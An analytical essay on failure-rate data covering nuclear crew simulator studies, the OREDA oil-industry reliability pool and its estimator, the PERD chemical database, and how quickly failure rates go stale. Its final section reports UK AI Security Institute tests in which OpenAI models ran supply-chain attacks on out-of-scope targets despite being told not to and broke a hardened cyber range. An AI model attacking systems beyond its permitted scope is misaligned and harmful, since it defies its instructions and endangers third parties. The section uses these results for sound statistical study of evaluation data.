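| Find and isolate the ruptured steam generator, without the usual radiation readings | 7 of 14 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
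| Reduce the reactor's pressure, with an extra pump fault | 2 of 14 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Find and isolate the ruptured steam generator, easier version | 1 of 14 | 0.013 to 0.25 |
| The easiest task after a tube rupture | 0 of 14 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |

The count in the first row leaves out much of what the crews faced. When the steam generators run dry, a crew can still cool the reactor by letting hot water out through relief valves and pumping cold water in. The procedure calls for this when the level in two steam generators falls below 12%. In the harder version of the scenario, two of the three level gauges had failed and would never show less than 12%. Most crews were also busy trying to restore the feedwater, as the procedure required, but the scenario's designers had made this impossible.

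Seven crews acted too late. The three that acted in time all count as successes, but only one acted because an operator had worked out that the readings were false. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition in the procedure.

The failure counts depend as much on the time limits as on the crews' decisions. Every crew eventually isolated the ruptured steam generator, even in the harder version, so all the failures in those two rows are crews that took too long. In the easier version, one crew exceeded the limit, and four more would have exceeded a limit two minutes shorter.

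### How good the predictions were

Many teams underestimated the error probabilities for the hardest tasks. For starting emergency cooling when readings were false, most predictions were above 0.1, so the teams expected trouble, but many were still below the range in the table. Some teams had not analysed diagnosis for the hard tasks. Others correctly described the conditions that would cause trouble but hardly changed their numbers.

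For the easier tasks, most predictions fell within the ranges, but this was a weak test because almost any prediction would fall within a range of 0.0001 to 0.13. The staff therefore also ranked the tasks by observed difficulty, including near misses, and compared that ranking with the predictions. The analyses as a group mostly followed the ranking, but many individual analyses did not, and some gave probabilities within a factor of ten of each other for tasks of very different difficulty.

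After the staff dropped the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining predictions spanned about a factor of ten for the loss of feedwater and, on average, about a factor of a hundred for the tube ruptures. No method was consistently high or low. This makes it harder for regulators to rely on a simple method as a conservative first screen, as they often do.

Analysts using methods that require them to write out the ways a crew might go wrong often anticipated what crews actually did. But the probabilities they assigned were no more reliably accurate than those from the simpler methods, apparently because they had little guidance on turning a good description into a probability.

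Half of the fourteen analyses used THERP, ASEP or SPAR-H, alone or with another method, so the fourteen results would probably not be a fair sample of independent opinion even if they agreed more closely.

The loss of feedwater also tested the dependence formulas. All seven crews that missed the first deadline started emergency cooling before the core would have been damaged, one with a minute to spare. Most analysts had used THERP's formulas for this second chance, and their estimates were too pessimistic. High dependence implies an error probability of at least 0.5, which would make the chance of all seven crews succeeding less than 1%. Moderate dependence implies an error probability of about 0.14, and all seven would then succeed about a third of the time, so the results do not rule it out.

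The crews also got new information between the two deadlines. Once the steam generators were dry, the level readings became flat lines at different heights, which made the failed gauges easier to spot. THERP's dependence levels are based mostly on fixed features, such as whether the same crew does both tasks, and an analyst who considers only those will miss such new information.

### The analyst's share of the spread

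Nearly every method in the international study had only one team, so a wide spread might come from the methods or from the analysts using them. One case suggests that the analysts matter a good deal. A Mexican team using ASEP did better on the loss of feedwater than on the tube ruptures. For the ruptures, the team had assumed that diagnosis was no longer a problem once a crew had started its emergency procedures. ASEP lets the analyst choose whether to include diagnosis, but it offered little guidance on that choice. The team may also have learned from the first set of results, which it saw before starting the second set.

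*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a smaller follow-up, using crews on an American plant's simulator, that was meant to confirm and extend these findings. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account. Several teams applied the same method, which makes it possible to separate an analyst's influence from the method's. The researchers also examined the use of plant visits to collect information. Those visits matter because the teams in the international study worked from written material, and some had to guess what it left out. At least one of the extreme predictions for the tube ruptures came from a wrong assumption.

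### Collecting human data on purpose

CORE-DATA, a British database from the University of Birmingham, was an attempt to gather human error probabilities from several industries. Boring and Blackman describe HEART as built on it, but the report they cite for the database is titled *Task Data Used in the Validation of THERP, HEART, and JHEDI*, which suggests that researchers used the data to test HEART. The difference matters because data used to develop a method cannot independently test it.

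Two later programmes use data from operators' routine simulator training. In the NRC's SACADA system, instructors record how a crew performed on each part of a training scenario and what conditions it faced. Under the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX framework, analysts count the errors in simulator records and divide by the number of opportunities for error. Routine training provides data on far more crews than an experiment can, and it lets analysts count the opportunities for error, which plant records don't show.

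The NRC also needed a method that could use such data. The agency and EPRI began work on the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly because the international study had favoured combining the best features of existing methods. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes the general version. In IDHEAS-ECA, a version with its own software, the NRC divides an action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst selects the ways each function could fail and the conditions that would make failure more likely, and the software calculates a probability.

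To get the numbers, NRC staff searched the literature and combined operating and simulator data from nuclear plants, operating data from other fields, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. This evidence base is much broader than SPAR-H's, and the staff documented it. But someone still has to judge how far a result from another field applies to a reactor crew. For example, an experiment in which interruptions double students' error rate is better evidence for the doubling than for the error rate itself.

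IDHEAS also combines conditions differently. Some conditions set a base probability and others modify it, and the modifiers add instead of multiplying. Multipliers of 10, 2 and 2 give 40 when multiplied, but 12 under the additive rule (1 + 9 + 1 + 1). This example compares only the arithmetic, because IDHEAS treats shortage of time separately. The choice of rule can thus change an estimate by more than a factor of three, even with the same data. The NRC had the basis for these rules reviewed through a literature search and interviews with developers of HRA methods, who know the evidence best but are hardly independent of it.

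### What simulator counts can support

Simulator data are strongest where errors are common. Seven failures among ten crews are enough to reject a predicted error probability of 0.01. For a rare error, even a very large programme would give only a rough estimate. If 500 crews each ran the same scenario once without a failure, the Jeffreys estimate would be 0.001, with a 95th percentile of nearly 0.004. Running the scenario again with the same crews would add little, because they would recognise it.

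Error probabilities are easier to estimate for individual procedural steps than for whole tasks. If fourteen crews each run four scenarios with 50 steps, they have 2,800 opportunities for an error, and at SPAR-H's nominal error probability for actions, 0.001, they would make about three. An analyst could therefore check that value fairly quickly. A step error rate is only a starting point for estimating the error probability of a whole task, because the steps are not independent and a crew may correct an error before it does any harm. One confused operator, for example, may make several errors in a row.

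A simulator also differs from a plant. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them more alert, and they know that nobody will be hurt. At Halden they used screens instead of the panels at their own plants, and they worked without one of their usual members, which increased the workload in the hardest task. These differences affect the counts in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect. The study covered only control room work, so it offers little direct evidence about a mechanic who leaves a valve closed after maintenance.

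## How competing oil companies share failure data

Some oil companies have pooled their failure records since the 1980s through a project called OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data), even though they compete with each other and work in many countries. Like the owner of a nuclear plant, an oil company rarely sees enough failures of one kind of machine to estimate a failure rate from its own records. American nuclear plants, by contrast, send their failure data to one industry organisation and have one national regulator.

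The records can also save money. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data* (Cunha, 2025) cites two oil companies that reported saving a total of 70 million dollars by choosing alternative designs, partly on the basis of reliability data.

### From a regulator's project to a company

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then Norway's offshore safety regulator, started OREDA in 1981 to collect data on safety equipment. According to OREDA's own history, a group of oil companies took over in 1983 and widened the scope to production equipment. The companies made their first handbook from failure and repair records already in their files. A conference paper, *OREDA* (1985), reports that the handbook covered about 150 items.

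The project has since run in phases, which now usually last three years. Some of them are listed here:

| Phase | Members | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1984 | 8 | First handbook |
| 1989–1992 | 10 | Second handbook |
| 1997–1999 | 10–11 | Third handbook, first international standard |
| 2002–2003 | 8 | Fourth handbook |
| 2009–2011 | 8–10 | Fifth handbook |
| 2012–2014 | 8–10 | Sixth handbook, dated 2015 |
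| 2018–2020 | 7 | Online access |

The fifteenth phase runs from January 2024 to December 2026 and includes lower-carbon energy equipment. OREDA's website gives contacts for five member companies on one page and six on another. Mergers may explain part of the decline in membership since the 1990s, but some companies left. Shell and ConocoPhillips were among the nine publishers of the latest handbook, OREDA (2015). *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, 2018) lists seven members, and neither company is among them.

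The trade magazine Offshore (2020) reported that the pool held data on more than 18,000 equipment units from almost 300 installations, with 43,000 failure records. That is over two failures per unit, far more than most nuclear components have, although the total includes minor faults. Failures are scarcer in the subsea part of the database, which Oil IT Journal put at 55,000 components with close to 3,000 failures, or about one failure for every 18 components.

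### What a member gives and gets

A company that wants to join must be able to collect and share suitable data. It describes its operations and records to the project manager, who checks whether they fit the database. According to OREDA, members then pay an annual fee and contribute data that meet minimum requirements for quality and volume.

New members also normally pay a late fee for data collected before they joined. The existing members set this fee, usually as a mixture of data and money. Without it, a company could get forty years of its competitors' records for one year's subscription.

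Each member collects its own data, using employees or contractors, and some have software that extracts records directly from their maintenance systems. The member checks the records, then the project manager checks them more thoroughly before adding them to the shared, anonymised database. The current project manager is a company called OPRAL. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF have also held the role. With an outside manager, members do not have to hand their raw records to a competitor.

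Access depends on what the user contributes:

| User | What they can see | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member company | The whole database | Data and annual fees |
| Member's contractor | Up to the whole database | Confidentiality agreement, and use only for that member |
| Associate member, typically a large equipment supplier | Part of the data | Cooperation agreement |
| Anyone else | Part of the data, online | Paid subscription |

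Outsiders can buy the two-volume 2015 handbook from OREDA for 6,000 Norwegian kroner. It lists failure rates, repair times, and which parts failed and how. SINTEF's *OREDA Handbook* page says that only participating companies can use the source data, so a buyer cannot recount the failures behind a rate.

A user who loses access to the database may not use data extracted from it for the next ten years. This discourages companies from joining only to copy the data and leave. But a platform may operate for decades, and an operator whose subscription lapsed would have to replace every OREDA figure in its risk model.

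The anonymity of the records probably has limits. OREDA does not explain on its public pages which details the project manager removes, but the estimator described below requires machines to be grouped by installation, so the records must keep at least a code for each installation unless somebody groups them beforehand. A small membership also makes it easier to guess where a record came from. If only two members had supplied data on a certain kind of compressor, either could recognise its own records and attribute the rest to the other.

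### Counting failures in the same way

OREDA's members had to agree on what to count, and their internal guideline became the basis of ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability and maintenance data in the petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries. The first edition appeared in the late 1990s. Its stated aims are to define the minimum data that companies should collect and to set a standard format for exchanging it (ISO, 2016).

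OREDA keeps linked records of equipment, failures and maintenance. Every machine under observation has an equipment record, even if it never fails. This avoids a problem that the early American analysts had with licensee event reports, which recorded failures but not how many machines had worked properly.

Each class of equipment has a drawing that shows its boundary. The equipment unit inside the boundary is divided into subunits, and these into maintainable items. In a compressor unit, for example, the control system is a subunit and the shaft seals are a maintainable item. An analyst with access to the records can therefore leave out control failures if the risk model already counts them elsewhere. The American pump data showed that this choice alone can change a failure rate by a factor of several.

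OREDA records the failure mode, such as a pump not starting, separately from its cause, such as corrosion. Its three severity classes (critical, degraded and incipient) closely resemble the ones Oak Ridge used for maintenance records. Eisinger and Clavé define a critical failure as an immediate and complete loss of function.

The classification of a failure depends only on what happened to the equipment unit. If one of two pumps stops and the other takes over, the failure is critical even though the platform loses no production. A PRA needs this rule because its event trees and fault trees account for the second pump separately.

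OREDA also counts degraded and incipient faults as failures, along with faults that staff discover during a test and have to repair. The total rate is therefore too high for a PRA, as with the Swedish failure reports. OREDA excludes time out of service for planned maintenance, and it counts a shutdown with an external cause only if somebody recorded maintenance work on the item.

Analysts can calculate failure rates by calendar time or operating time. Suppose a company observes a fire pump for two years, or 17,520 hours, and the pump runs for 100 of those hours and fails twice. Its failure rate is 0.00011 per calendar hour or 0.02 per operating hour, about 175 times as high. As with the standby diesels, the right choice depends on what causes the failures, and an analyst has to multiply the rate by the same kind of hours used to calculate it.

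### The OREDA estimator

The handbook combines machines from installations with different weather, maintenance and manufacturers. Its estimator assumes that each installation has its own constant failure rate and that these rates vary between installations. Cunha sets out the calculation. With $k_i$ failures in $t_i$ hours at installation $i$, and $m$ installations in total, it has four steps:

1. Calculate the pooled rate, $\hat\lambda_1 = \sum k_i / \sum t_i$.
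2. Measure how far the installations depart from it, $V = \sum (k_i - \hat\lambda_1 t_i)^2 / t_i$.
3. Subtract the part that chance would explain, and convert the rest to a variance between installations:

$\hat\sigma^2 = \left(V - (m-1)\hat\lambda_1\right) \dfrac{S_1}{S_1^2 - S_2}$, where $S_1 = \sum t_i$ and $S_2 = \sum t_i^2$.

4. Take a weighted average of the installations' own rates, $k_i/t_i$, with weights $1/(\hat\lambda_1/t_i + \hat\sigma^2)$.

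A gamma distribution with that mean and variance then describes the population, and an analyst can use it as a prior. Its parameters are $a$ = mean²/variance and $b$ = mean/variance.

Here is an invented example with four platforms:

| Platform | Failures | Million hours | Failures per million hours | Failures expected at the pooled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
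| C | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 0.1 | 80 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

The pooled rate is 20 per million hours and $V$ is 420. If all four platforms had the same true rate, $V$ would be about 3 × 20 = 60, so the excess is 360. $S_2$ is 0.30, which gives a variance of 360/0.7, or about 514, and a standard deviation of 23 per million hours. The weighted mean is 27.7.

The two methods give very different ranges:

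| | Failures divided by hours | OREDA estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | Gamma(20.5, 1 million hours) | Gamma(1.49, 54,000 hours) |
| Estimate per million hours | 20 | 27.7 |
| 90% range | 14 to 28 | 3 to 72 |

(The first distribution is the Jeffreys one, whose mean is 20.5.)

The narrower range, like the NRC's pooled distributions, assumes that the platforms are alike, and three of the four have observed rates outside it. Platform D's record makes that assumption hard to believe. If D's true rate were 20 failures per million hours, the chance of eight or more failures in 100,000 hours would be only about 1 in 900.

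More data from the same platforms would make the problem worse. If every platform had ten times as many failures in ten times as many hours, the pooled range would shrink to about 18 to 22. The standard deviation between platforms would hardly change, rising from 23 to 24, because more hours do not make the platforms more alike. Somebody estimating the rate for a fifth platform needs the wider, between-platform distribution.

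The estimator's mean is higher because it weights the platforms almost equally when their rates differ a lot. A simple average of the four rates would be 30. When the rates differ little, the weights become nearly proportional to hours and the mean approaches the pooled rate.

The NRC's empirical Bayes method starts from the same assumption but needs a computer search, while OREDA's formulas need only a spreadsheet. For the uneven record of ten plants in the earlier example, OREDA's formulas give Gamma(1.29, 1,290 hours), almost the same as the Gamma(1.25, 1,250 hours) from the search. The results differ more when all ten failures are at one plant. OREDA's formulas then give a shape parameter of 0.11, and the search gives 0.03.

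Step 3 can also give a negative variance. This would happen in the example without platform D, so all the evidence that the platforms differ comes from that one small record. When the variance is negative, OREDA uses the ordinary sample variance of the installations' rates instead. If those rates are identical, the variance is zero and a gamma distribution can't be fitted. Cunha notes that ISO 14224 describes the same procedure but has a different rule for choosing the variance.

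### Weaknesses in the data

Members choose which equipment to collect data on in each phase, so some of the data become old. Recent phases had concentrated on subsea equipment, and OREDA had too few new records for the 2009 handbook's volume on topside equipment (the machinery above the water), so it reused data from 1993–1999. All 131 compressors and all 88 gas turbines in that edition came from the older data, as did 160 of the 212 pumps. The latest handbook, OREDA (2015), uses data from 2000–2009, some of which had also appeared in the previous edition.

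The quality of the records also varies with how carefully each member's staff write up repairs. OREDA's work in 2012–2014 included quality checks on data already in its database. Incipient failures are probably the least comparable, since one company may record every small leak while another waits until the leak needs a repair. The estimator cannot separate this difference in recording from a difference in reliability between their installations.

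**Early failures and wear.** Cunha criticises the assumption of a constant failure rate because equipment degrades and conditions change. She instead uses a Weibull model, in which the rate can rise or fall with age. If each repair leaves the machine as it was just before it failed, the expected number of failures by time $t$ is $(t/\alpha)^\beta$. The rate is constant when $\beta$ is 1 and falls with age when $\beta$ is smaller.

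If $\beta$ is 0.5 and a machine has one expected failure in its first year, it has only one more expected failure in the next three. A company that collected data only in those three years would record about 0.33 failures per year, a third of the first-year rate. An analyst who used that figure for a new platform would badly underestimate its start-up problems. This could happen in practice, because a three-year campaign may easily miss the early life of an older machine.

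Buyers may need a failure rate for equipment that works in harsher conditions than the industry average. Rausand's *Reliability Databases* shows one way to adjust the generic rate. The analyst scores factors such as environment and test frequency against the industry norm, weights the scores and multiplies the generic rate by their sum. In his example, a rate of 2.6 failures per million hours becomes 10.2 for equipment under 400 metres of water. About half of the multiplier comes from a score of 10 for the underwater location, and the method does not specify how large such a score should be.

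OREDA has formal agreements with a few subsea manufacturers, which can use part of the data to improve their products. Other manufacturers have no such agreement but could buy a subscription. Limiting access makes it harder for manufacturers to learn why their equipment fails. But full access would let them see how their rivals' products performed, and might make members less frank about failures.

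### A chemical industry pool that stayed small

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), tried to build a similar pool for chemical plants and refineries. CCPS's *Bylaws for the Process Equipment Reliability Database* (1997) established the project, usually called PERD. In September 1998, Inspectioneering (1998) reported that the first phase was nearly finished and would provide the basis for an industry-wide database.

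The designers wanted better data than companies could extract from old maintenance records. *Guidelines for improving plant reliability through data collection and analysis*, a CCPS handbook, covers certification of subscribers, spot checks and field verification, in addition to the companies' own quality control.

Some companies did contribute. *Semi-Automated Work Process for Capturing Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (Thomas, Horner and colleagues, 2010) describes how Air Products and Chevron used a valve-testing shop whose software was compatible with PERD's. Trained technicians recorded each relief valve's condition on arrival, and the results could go into the shared database. This is a good way to collect failure data, because the technicians had to test the valves anyway and they recorded the valves that passed as well as those that failed.

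PERD does not seem to have become the industry-wide database that CCPS planned. AIChE's *PERD Taxonomy Purchase Form* offers definitions for only three kinds of equipment (instrument loops, piping circuits and spring-operated relief valves), plus two that describe the plant and its units. By comparison, OREDA's 2015 handbook covers 25 equipment classes. AIChE's *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD)* page has listed the project as "Project Complete" since December 2016. The project accepts no volunteers, but the page still invites companies to submit data. AIChE was still promoting the database in its *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) WebEx, 10/31/17* (2017).

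The reasons are uncertain. The quality requirements may have been too demanding for companies before the pool had enough data to offer them in return. In its later invitation, CCPS accepts an ordinary Excel spreadsheet, which suggests that it wanted to make contributing easier. OREDA was also started by a regulator and had a small group of companies with similar platforms. Chemical plants use a wider range of processes and fluids, so a pool of their data would have to be larger to provide useful averages for each kind of service.

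### Competition law and liability

Competition law generally restricts what rivals may tell each other, especially about prices and production plans. Failure data are mostly technical, but recent records of downtime could reveal how much a competitor can produce. Large buyers could also use shared failure rates to agree to boycott a particular supplier.

OREDA's arrangements reduce these risks. An outside manager handles the submissions, the shared records are anonymised, and non-members can buy some of the results. The summary of membership rules on OREDA's website does not mention competition law, so it is unclear how far the law influenced the design. Existing members still set the fee for joining late and could use it to keep a smaller rival out. Subscriptions for non-members make this less serious, but they do not include the full database.

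Under its bylaws, PERD's purpose is to help prevent catastrophic accidents. This public purpose makes cooperation between competitors easier to justify, but it would not excuse them for also exchanging commercial plans.

OREDA became a private company limited by guarantee on 24 November 2023, according to the UK company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for OREDA (15306943)*). Members of such a company normally owe only a fixed sum if it cannot pay its debts. This limit does not cover claims over an accident on a member's own platform. Joining a pool could even weaken a member's defence against such a claim if the claimant could show that the member had seen high failure rates for its equipment and done nothing.

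A related CCPS pool, the Process Safety Incident Database, has explicit confidentiality terms. CCPS excludes government bodies and regulators from membership, whereas the American nuclear regulator receives the industry's component records under contract. Participating companies may use the information only internally, and each should submit at least one incident a year. CCPS promises to disclose only what participants have agreed to, except "as required by law", so a company cannot assume its reports would stay secret in a lawsuit.

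## How long a failure rate stays valid, for reactors and for AI

OREDA's 2009 handbook reused compressor records that were at least about ten years old. Whether that does any harm depends on how fast compressors' failure rates change. Reactor equipment has changed slowly enough that data several years old remain useful. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a measured failure rate may be out of date within months.

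### How much reactor failure rates have fallen

The NRC's 2007 report states that components have become significantly more reliable since the 1970s. Older tables are a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because their compilers counted failures in different ways. The 2007 report and the NRC's 2020 update are easier to compare, since both use the industry's own database. These are failures divided by exposure:

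| Event | 1998–2002 | 2006–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diesel generator fails to start | 0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| Diesel generator fails in its first hour under load | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |
| Diesel generator fails after its first hour, per hour | 0.00084 | 0.0011 |
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start | 0.0013 | 0.00055 |
| Standby turbine-driven pump fails to start | 0.0060 | 0.0047 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close | 0.0011 | 0.00058 |

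Diesels became much better at starting but no better at running. The total failure probability over an eight-hour run is 0.0128 with the older data and 0.0133 with the newer, so the improvement in starting does not lower the estimate in a PRA that models an eight-hour run. Chance could easily explain the rise in first-hour failures, but the rise in later failures is close to the limit of what chance would normally produce.

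Changes in the records can also look like changes in the equipment. Standby turbine-driven pumps had no failures after the first hour in 6,803 hours of older data, but 17 in 4,454 hours of newer data. At the newer rate, the older data should have contained about 26. It seems unlikely that the pumps got that much worse, and the 2007 report also mentions three such failures in about 2,800 hours of running described in licensee event reports. The older database probably missed some failures or counted too many hours.

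### Choosing the years to count

The NRC chose 1998–2002 as a compromise. A longer period gives analysts more failures to count, but more of them reflect how plants used to perform. Three years would have been enough to estimate the rates of common failures, and the extra two helped with the rare ones. If a rate changed steadily over the five years, the higher values on one side of 2000 would balance the lower values on the other, and the average would still be right for 2000.

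The analysts used eight years of data for leaks, which are rarer. For most initiating events, they tried several starting years between 1988 and 1998, tested each period for a trend, and kept the one that showed the least sign of it. With only a few events, though, a test will usually miss a real trend.

A special rule applied to an event that had happened only twice since 1988, both times in the first three years. That pattern has a 4% chance if the rate is constant, so the rule started the data period at the first year without an event. Suppose the two events happened in 1988 and 1989 and the industry ran for 90 critical years each year. Counting all 15 years gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.0019 per critical year, while starting in 1990 gives 0.0004. If the early events were only bad luck, the rule lowers the estimate by more than a factor of four without justification.

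The 2007 report suggested comparing data from 2003–2007 with the existing figures and replacing those figures only if performance had changed. The updates before 2020 instead kept 1998 as the starting year, so the data period grew to 13 years and then 18. The 2020 update switched to the latest 15 years, which the NRC considered recent enough to reflect current performance and long enough to provide sufficient data.

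Ma (2022), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*, lists the periods for the NRC's different analyses. Most estimates use 15 years and most trend tests use ten. The analysis of how long losses of offsite power last goes back to 1997, because the data from 2006 onwards did not fit the lognormal distribution that the method assumes. That is a weak reason for including older data, especially since Ma also reports that these outages have been getting longer. (They have become less frequent.)

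Ma found that between 2011 and 2020 motor-operated valves became less likely to fail and most emergency diesels became less likely to fail to start, so the 15-year averages for 2006–2020 probably overstate their current failure rates. In the one opposite trend, the diesels that power a particular emergency cooling system at some boiling-water reactors became more likely to fail to start. However, the 2020 update lists only four such failures in 15 years, which is too few to give this trend much weight.

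The midpoint of the 2020 update's period is mid-2013. The diesels' failure-to-start rate fell by about 4.5% a year between the midpoints of the two periods in the table. If that decline continued, the rate in mid-2026 would be about 0.0012, a little over half the published figure.

### Whether bad plants stay bad

Failure rates also change at individual plants. The study behind the NRC's finding that most of the worst plants of the late 1980s and early 1990s later became ordinary performers, Eide (2005), in *Characteristics of Nuclear Power Plant Performance*, listed the ten worst plants in 1997–1999 on each of several measures and checked how many were among the ten worst again in 2001–2003. The last column here is the number we would expect if both lists were random, with 69 pressurised-water and 34 boiling-water reactors:

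| Measure | On the first list | Also on the second | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reactor trips, pressurised-water | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Loss of the steam condenser, pressurised-water | 8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary reactor trips, boiling-water | 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Loss of the steam condenser, boiling-water | 10 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Diesel generators | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Standby turbine-driven pumps | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |

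Eide concluded that periods of poor performance generally last from one to several years, with a possible exception for initiating events at boiling-water reactors. That exception may be due to chance, since two lists of ten reactors drawn at random from the same 34 would have at least five in common about one time in ten.

The comparison with chance also suggests that luck could explain the result. With so few events per plant, a list of the ten worst will include ordinary plants that were unlucky, as Eide acknowledges. Those plants would drop off the next list even if no one fixed anything.

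Eide examined yearly counts of ordinary trips at pressurised-water reactors from 1988 to 2002. In 64 of 1,014 plant-years, the number of trips had a probability below 5% at the industry's average rate. Chance alone would produce about 51 such years. Ten of the 64 formed five pairs of consecutive years at the same plant, compared with about four pairs expected if the unusual years were scattered at random. A bad year was therefore hardly more likely than usual after another bad year.

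However, some bad spells were probably not due to chance. In 2001–2003, four of the ten plants with the worst diesels were also among the ten with the worst turbine-driven pumps. If both lists were drawn at random from about a hundred plants, the chance of that much overlap would be around 1%. In 1997–1999 the lists shared only one plant, and Eide could not explain the difference.

Luck and quick repairs both make a plant's last three years a poor forecast of its next three. The NRC's risk models had used plant-specific failure rates where plants seemed to differ significantly. After this review, the agency used industry averages for most purposes.

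### More data or newer data

A simple calculation shows how the best period depends on the speed of change. Suppose the industry has $n$ failures a year and analysts average the last $T$ years. They count about $nT$ failures, and chance gives that count a squared relative error of $1/(nT)$. If the rate drifts by a fraction $g$ each year, the average describes the middle of the period, $T/2$ years ago, and so is off by about $gT/2$. The total squared relative error is

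$E^2 = \dfrac{1}{nT} + \left(\dfrac{gT}{2}\right)^2$

A longer period makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$T = \left(\dfrac{2}{n g^2}\right)^{1/3}$

The drift rates below are assumed, so the figures are illustrative. The number of failures per year in the middle row is about the same as for diesels failing to start (136 in 15 years), and the number in the top row is about the same as for check valves failing to close (5 in 15 years). A rate that doubles or halves every year has a $g$ of about 0.69.

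| Failures per year | Drift of 3% a year | Drift of 10% a year | Doubling or halving every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 19 years | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 9 | 6 years | 2.8 years | 9 months |
| 100 | 2.8 years | 15 months | 4 months |

At the diesels' drift of 4.5% a year, rather than the assumed 3%, the best period is a little under five years, close to the NRC's original choice. Fifteen years would be best for diesels only if their drift were below 1% a year, but it is more reasonable for the table's many rows with few failures. Varying the period by row would be more accurate but harder to maintain and explain.

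Choosing slightly the wrong period adds little error. At a drift of 3% a year and nine failures a year, the typical error is 16% for the best period, 17% for five years and 24% for 15 years. At a $g$ of 0.69, even the best period gives an error of about 46%. The formula is only approximate for such fast changes, and it leaves out the delay between collecting the data and using the estimate.

An analyst could also fit a trend line and use its value at the end of the period. This removes the error from a steady drift but quadruples the squared error from chance. For the diesels, a trend fitted to 15 years of data would have an error of about 17%, almost as low as that of the best simple average. The estimate would be poor if the trend had recently stopped or reversed.

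### Giving old data less weight

Dropping a failure entirely on its fifteenth anniversary is rather arbitrary. Analysts can instead give old data a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the older record has $n_0$ failures in time $T_0$ and the newer one has $n$ failures in time $T$, a gamma prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ becomes

Gamma(a + w·n₀ + n, b + w·T₀ + T).

A weight of 1 treats the records as equally relevant, and a weight of 0 ignores the older one. For failures per demand, the weight applies equally to failures and demands. Adding the diesels' 1998–2002 record to their 2006–2020 record at full weight raises the estimate from 0.0022 to 0.0027. Adding it at a weight of 0.2 raises the estimate only to about 0.0024.

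The weight given to data can also fall gradually with age. For nine failures a year and a drift of 3%, the best choice is to give each year's data about 73% of the weight of the next year's. Under the assumptions above, this weighting has exactly the same error as the best fixed period, but it avoids the jump in the estimate when an old failure drops out of a fixed period.

When equipment changes all at once, an analyst needs a different way to set the weight. Suppose a redesign typically changes the logarithm of the failure rate by an amount $\tau$. The old record then has a squared error of about $1/n_0 + \tau^2$ as evidence about the new design. It is worth as much as $n_0/(1 + n_0\tau^2)$ failures of the new design, which corresponds to a weight of

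$w = \dfrac{1}{1 + n_0\tau^2}$

The old record is worth at most $1/\tau^2$ new failures, however long it is. That limit is 100 failures if redesigns typically change rates by 10%, and about two if they typically double or halve them.

### AI models that change within months

A new AI model resembles a redesign more than a slow drift, and the change between versions can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran three OpenAI models through simulated security tests and recorded how often each carried out a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people use) on targets outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

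The newest model's rate was 4.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that were a typical change between versions, $\tau$ would be about 1.5, and any number of tests on the older model would count for less than half an observed failure of the newer one. The Jeffreys prior contributes about as much without any data. This single comparison shows that such jumps happen, but not that they are typical.

The percentages would fit 14, 3 and 0 attacks in 48 runs of each model. If those were the counts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two newer models. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is less certain, because if they had the same true rate, there would be a 12% chance that all three attacks came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst who pooled the two older models would have had 3 attacks in 96 runs and put the chance of 14 or more in the next 48 at less than one in 100,000. The NRC's pooled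 priors can also understate a failure rate that has risen since the data were collected.

A rate can also rise from zero to nearly one. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's success rate would be lower if unfinished runs counted as failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The Jeffreys estimate from those attempts is 0.96, with a 5th percentile of about 0.86.

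Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The advice came in December 2026, so some of those analyses were less than a year old. The centre's Peter Haigh also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

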